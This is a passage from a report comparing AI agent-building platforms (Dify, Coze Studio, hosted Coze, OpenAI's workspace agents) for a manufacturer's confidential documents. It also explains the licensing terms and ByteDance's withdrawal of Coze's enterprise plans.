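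Other reviewers lean towards Dify. flag92 says it has deeper workflow features and is more neutral between suppliers. Sherry prefers Dify's use of PostgreSQL as its database. Dify supports about as wide a range of models as Coze. *Dify*, a page by the IT consultancy noze, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure, Hugging Face and local models run with Ollama.

flag92 also describes a convenient route for companies with sensitive data: build a prototype on hosted Coze, then export it to Coze Studio. Wilson found no way to do this on release day. The manufacturer should try it with one small workflow before planning around it.

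### What Dify's licence allows

Dify calls its licence open source, but it adds conditions to Apache 2.0. Duan reproduces the full text in a message to a mailing list of the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source. Companies may use Dify commercially, including as the hidden engine of another product. They need a commercial licence in two cases:

- **Several tenants.** Nobody may run a "multi-tenant environment" without Dify's written permission. The licence counts each workspace, a separate area for data and settings, as one tenant.
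- **Removing the logo.** Anyone who uses Dify's own screens must leave its logo and copyright notices in place. A company that builds its own screens and uses Dify only behind them is exempt.

Duan suspects that the conditions Dify adds to the Apache 2.0 licence conflict with the rule that an open-source licence may not exclude particular fields of use. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, classes Dify's licence as commercial in its entry *Dify Exception to Apache 2.0*.

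noze describes the tenant rule as a ban on competing hosted services and considers the terms very permissive for a company's internal use. The text is stricter than that. Suppose the manufacturer puts personnel files in one workspace and supplier contracts in another, so that buyers can't read disciplinary records. By the licence's definition it now has two tenants, even though it has no outside customers. Two separate installations with one workspace each might avoid the problem, but it would be safer to ask Dify first.

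Coze Studio's plain Apache 2.0 licence has no such limit. Wilson judged it the most lenient of the three he compared, since n8n's restricts users to internal business purposes. One developer joked on Coze Studio's issue tracker that people who used to copy Coze could now use it.

Dify's restrictions protect its income. In the March 2026 announcement, it reported raising $30 million at a $180 million valuation, in a round led by the investment firm HSG. It planned to spend part of the money on a product team for enterprise performance and compliance. TMTPOST's commentary describes Dify's business as selling control, because customers pay to keep data on their own premises and manage the system themselves. The manufacturer is one such customer. Dify therefore has a strong reason to maintain its code, while ByteDance can earn money from Doubao and Volcano Engine even if Coze Studio falls behind.

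### OpenAI retires GPTs and Agent Builder

OpenAI is retiring GPTs on all ChatGPT plans and moving their creators to plugins, which are packages of instructions, reference files and connected apps. This makes an OpenAI plugin closer to a whole GPT than to a Coze plugin.

People with personal accounts can no longer create GPTs. This rule was in place by 18 August 2026, when a user quoted it in *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum. Most Enterprise customers lost the ability to create GPTs on 26 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. OpenAI is due to retire their existing GPTs on 11 December 2026. Customers with an approved delay, and those in the US government's FedRAMP security programme, have until 11 February 2027.

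Agent Builder was OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Coze's workflow canvas. OpenAI's *Node reference* describes it as a visual canvas where builders connect boxes to set the order of steps. OpenAI launched it on 6 October 2025 and announced its withdrawal on 3 June 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date.

In an update to *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), OpenAI recommends two replacements: its Agents SDK for developers who want to keep a workflow as code, and workspace agents for those who would rather describe the task in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) calls these agents "an evolution of GPTs". A team shares them, and they can carry out long tasks across its tools. Neither replacement is a canvas for office staff who want fixed steps but can't program.

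The change is also costly for people who used Agent Builder to build for clients. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a developer with several clients objects that running the server side without OpenAI's hosting would make the work uneconomic. The supplier of self-hosted software can stop issuing updates but can't switch off a copy that is already running.

### Choosing an assistant for confidential documents

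If the manufacturer's documents must never leave its network, it can choose between Dify and Coze Studio, using local models for both answering and searching. Dify is the better choice for most companies, because its developers still change the code every week and Coze Studio has serious flaws with no listed fix. One of those flaws lets a user read data tables in another workspace, so the manufacturer cannot rely on separate workspaces to keep personnel files and contracts apart, even though Coze Studio's licence allows that setup.

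Coze Studio could still suit a company with experienced Go programmers who are willing to maintain their own copy, or a consultancy that wants to sell assistants under its own brand without buying a licence from Dify. The consultancy's prices should cover security fixes and a separate installation for each client.

If the manufacturer's policy allows an outside supplier to hold its documents and its employees already use ChatGPT, a workspace agent is probably the simplest option. A new GPT is not worth building, even where OpenAI still permits it. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on data from Business, Enterprise and Edu customers. It may train on data from consumer plans unless the user opts out, so employees should not upload contracts to personal accounts. The manufacturer must also check any outside service the agent calls, because OpenAI does not control how that service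 stores the data it receives. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* explains that administrators could limit GPTs' calls to approved web domains, and the manufacturer should look for a similar control in workspace agents.

Hosted Coze fits best when employees work in Feishu or WeChat and the documents are not very sensitive, such as product manuals or holiday rules. Agentic Radar's *Coze (ByteDance)* describes its pricing as freemium, so a small team can try it at little cost. Hosted Coze is now hard to recommend to new customers for confidential contracts, because ByteDance set 30 November 2026 as the date to stop selling the enterprise plans.

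## Why ByteDance is withdrawing Coze's enterprise plans

ByteDance says it is withdrawing Coze's enterprise plans because of product integration, and it has given few further details. The most likely explanation is that, by mid-2026, Coze did much the same work as Doubao Work, ByteDance's new office agent. Coze's platform sales also appear to have been small.

### From a canvas to an office agent

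China.com's *字节AI开发平台“扣子”企业版下架* (2026) ("Enterprise edition of ByteDance's AI development platform Coze withdrawn") lists the main changes to Coze in the year after its open-source release. In December 2025, ByteDance renamed the development platform Coze Coding (扣子编程) and refocused it on applications written entirely in code by AI. Users describe what they want in ordinary language, and a model writes the program. For example, an analyst could now request a daily news briefing in a paragraph instead of building it by connecting boxes.

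Version 2.5 followed in April 2026 with Agent World, which was meant for agents that run for long periods and act on their own. The analyst's agent might follow the news all day instead of running once each morning. Version 3.0, in May, let several people and agents work together across devices. For example, one agent could collect stories and another could check them while two colleagues edited the result.

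In July, ByteDance raised the monthly price of the Enterprise Standard plan from 498 to 980 yuan. According to DoNews, the plan went from two seats to five and gained project spaces and multi-agent collaboration. The price per person fell from 249 to 196 yuan for a company that filled every seat, but almost doubled for a company with only two users. ByteDance said at the time that the new features would raise its service and maintenance costs.

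### The merger into Doubao

ByteDance was reorganising its AI business that summer. On 30 July it merged the Feishu product team into Doubao's, according to ifeng Tech's *一年卖了5000万，第一批明星AI产品还是下线了* (2026) ("They sold 50 million in a year, but the first star AI products are still going offline"). A week later, chief executive Liang Rubo told staff that the company should focus on a "thick trunk" of core businesses, and hoped Doubao would become part of it.

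The Coze team joined Doubao on 24 August, together with the team behind TRAE, ByteDance's AI coding product. The plan at the time, according to DoNews' *TRAE、扣子并入豆包* (2026) ("TRAE and Coze merge into Doubao"), was to combine Coze and TRAE Work with Doubao's workplace features and keep TRAE's programming tools as a separate line under the Doubao brand. ByteDance said existing users' rights would not be affected.

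Doubao Work launched the next day. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026), it breaks a task into steps, calls the tools it needs and, with the user's permission, operates a computer across different programs. It is closely integrated with Feishu, so it can work where a company already keeps its documents and conversations.

By December, companies could also use Doubao Work to create shared agents, which is closer to what Coze's enterprise customers were paying for. TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026) explains that each agent can have a name, department and manager, and joins the organisation through an approval process. Employees assign it work in chats, documents and meetings. With authorisation, the agent can also query and update business systems, such as customer records.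 ByteDance says more than 1,000 companies have connected to the service, but not how many pay or came from Coze.

### The notice of 29 October 2026

Just over nine weeks after the merger, ByteDance published its notice on Coze's enterprise plans. Southern Metropolis Daily's *字节AI应用“扣子”将全面下线* (2026) gives the terms in full:

| Date | Plans | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2026 | Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Flagship | Sales to new customers stop |
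| 31 December 2026 | Older Personal Advanced, Team and Enterprise plans bought through Volcano Engine | Service ends, and ByteDance refunds any unused period |
| 31 December 2027 | Current enterprise plans | Service ends |

Existing customers can still renew and add seats, but no purchase can run past the end of 2027. A company that renews on 1 April 2027 can therefore buy at most nine months. Customers who had signed a contract but not yet placed an order must ask their account manager what happens next.

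The newspaper's headline, which translates as "ByteDance's AI app Coze will go completely offline", is wrong. The article lists only the plans above, and China.com says Coze as a whole is not closing. Personal plans continue, except for the older one in the table.

ByteDance described the halt in new sales as a pause. According to National Business Daily's *字节旗下扣子：推进企业级服务产品整合升级* (2026) ("ByteDance's Coze: integrating and upgrading enterprise products"), ByteDance intends to offer enterprise customers other products and plans. It also promised to announce later how customers can export and back up their conversations, memory, files, coding projects and low-code workflows.

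No such instructions appear to have followed by 4 December, a serious problem for customers on the older plans, who have less than four weeks left. Even with a good export tool, moving may take a lot of work. Tencent closed Yuanqi, its own no-code agent platform, on 9 November and directed users to its enterprise platform, ADP. ifeng Tech reports that those users had to rewrite prompts, set up custom tools again and reconnect their WeChat public accounts. Coze Studio, a possible destination for Coze workflows, has had no known code changes since April.

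### Coze becomes TRAE Lite in China

On 4 December, ByteDance announced that the Chinese Coze service will become TRAE Lite (TRAE 轻量版) on 11 December, according to ITHome's *字节“扣子”品牌12月11日起将升级为TRAE轻量版* (2026) ("ByteDance's Coze brand to become TRAE Lite from 11 December"). Users will keep their existing features, benefits and workspace data. They can also link a TRAE account to pool their credits and use a paid membership in both products.

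The main site moves from coze.cn to lite.trae.cn, and Coze Coding moves to code-lite.trae.cn. The old addresses will redirect visitors until 7 January 2027 and then stop working. Addresses for deployed services and existing API calls stay the same for now, so a company's software should keep running, but its staff will need to log in again and update their bookmarks and internal instructions.

ITHome's report lists new names for the personal plans but no replacement for the enterprise ones. The move also differs from the August plan to combine Coze with Doubao's workplace features. ByteDance may have decided to serve companies through Doubao Work and individual builders through TRAE. That would fit a prediction in TMTPOST's commentary a month earlier that Coze's office functions would go to Doubao Work and Coze itself would return to serving developers.

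Neither announcement appears to affect the international version. All the web addresses ITHome lists belong to the Chinese service, and the enterprise plans in the October notice are priced in yuan. ByteDance does not seem to have announced anything similar for coze.com. But the company has shown it will withdraw business plans soon after a reorganisation, so a foreign company has reason to ask about the service's future before signing a long contract.

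### Overlap with Doubao Work

In *Coze企业版将下线，独立开发工具生存空间被AI办公挤占* ("Coze's enterprise edition to close as office AI squeezes independent development tools"), Jiemian News reporter Xiao (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that ByteDance now treats Doubao Work as its core AI product. The source said that Doubao Work shared some of Coze's enterprise customers and functions, which made integration inevitable. Xiao also tried Coze and found that it now directed users towards Coze Coding instead of the drag-and-drop canvas. In Xiao's view, little difference remained between Coze and Doubao Work.

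One unnamed source is weak evidence, but the account agrees with ByteDance's official reason and with the order of events. The July price rise also supports it. ByteDance would have had little reason to add seats and features to its enterprise plans if it already planned to withdraw them, so it probably made the decision during or after the summer reorganisation.

ByteDance itself created much of the overlap between Coze and Doubao Work. It had been moving Coze into office work since it tested Coze Space in April 2025, more than a year before Doubao Work arrived, and versions 2.5 and 3.0 went further in that direction. TMTPOST points out that companies then had to guess which of the two to buy. Doubao Work had the better position because it was built into Feishu and belonged to the brand Liang wanted to strengthen.

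### A small market

The market research firm IDC measured China's market for agent-building platforms for the first time in its report on 2025. ByteDance led both halves of it, with Coze in the public cloud, where customers use a shared online service, and with HiAgent in private deployment, where they install the software in their own data centres. ifeng Tech reports the figures:

| Market in 2025 | Total revenue | Leading product | Share | Implied revenue |
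|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | 250 million yuan | Coze | 19.3% | About 48 million yuan |
| Private deployment | 1.75 billion yuan | HiAgent | 17.8% | About 312 million yuan |

Coze's estimated revenue is 48.25 million yuan (250 million × 0.193), or about $7 million. That equals roughly 8,000 full-year Enterprise Standard subscriptions at the old price of 498 yuan a month. By the same method, HiAgent earned more than six times as much.

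IDC's public-cloud figure covers only sales of the platform itself and excludes payments for model use, implementation services and hardware. The 48 million yuan is therefore a poor measure of what Coze was worth to ByteDance, because a customer on a cheap Coze plan could still spend heavily on Doubao models through Volcano Engine.

ByteDance has not published Coze's revenue, renewal rate or service costs, so the available figures are not enough to establish ifeng Tech's conclusion that even the market leader could not support itself. They show that platform sales were small for a company of ByteDance's size, but not whether Coze made a profit or a loss. They also cover only one year, so they do not show how fast the market was growing.

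Competitors were retreating too, which suggests a problem wider than Coze. Tencent, whose cloud business had 12.6% of the public-cloud market, closed Yuanqi. Xiao reports that Baidu, whose cloud business had 13.9%, reduced its no-code application builder, Miaoda, to a function inside its office assistant.

But the small market alone doesn't explain why ByteDance favoured Doubao Work, which also has to persuade Chinese companies to pay for online software. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the enterprise AI company AInnovation, told Yicai that these companies are not yet in the habit of paying for it. Doubao Work's advantage may lie in how it can charge. DoNews argues that a company with an existing office product can include an agent in the current subscription, or earn money from extra seats and model use. A separate platform has to find its own customers and convince them to pay for another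 tool.

### Models that plan their own steps

Builders drew workflows on Coze because early models could not reliably plan the steps. An employee at a large company's office AI business told Xiao that agents that plan for themselves have replaced agent-building platforms for many users. DoNews calls the workflow canvas a temporary product of weak models.

OpenAI's retirement of Agent Builder, its own visual canvas, supports this view. But by the time of the notice, Coze also let users describe a task and leave the steps to a model, so an outdated canvas cannot be the direct reason ByteDance is withdrawing Coze's enterprise plans. Better models probably mattered indirectly. They pushed Coze from drawing workflows towards completing office tasks, which brought it into competition with Doubao Work.

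Fixed workflows are still useful. A bank that checks every loan application against the same rules needs to follow the same steps each time and keep a record of them. The employee who spoke to Xiao expects open development platforms to remain useful to large companies with complicated processes, private installations or many systems to connect. Dify sells to such customers, and HiAgent's lead in private deployment gives ByteDance a reason to keep serving them too.

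### The removal of user-made agents from Doubao

The withdrawal of Coze's enterprise plans is separate from ByteDance's July 2026 decision to end user-made agents in its Doubao chatbot. On 4 July, ByteDance announced that users could no longer create agents in Doubao from 15 July, and that existing ones would stop working. Users could view their agents' settings and chat histories until 15 October, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao and Alibaba’s Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026). Alibaba made the same announcement for its Qwen chatbot that day, and Tencent's Yuanbao had removed its entry point for user-made agents on 30 June.

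China's interim rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July. ifeng Tech links the removals to these rules, which treat users' emotional dependence on an AI as a regulatory concern. It suggests the companies found the limits too vague and preferred to drop the feature. The timing makes this plausible, but TechNode notes only that the dates coincided.

The rules do not appear to have changed Coze directly. ByteDance kept its agent-building tools open and added features to the enterprise plans the same month. Its October notice cites product integration, not regulation. A companion character built on Coze could still fall under the rules, but a workflow that sorts invoices probably would not.

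Some Coze builders may nevertheless have lost a place to publish. The Chinese version let them publish agents to Doubao, and it is unclear whether those were among the user-made agents ByteDance switched off. Builders who relied on Doubao may want to check that their agents still work there.
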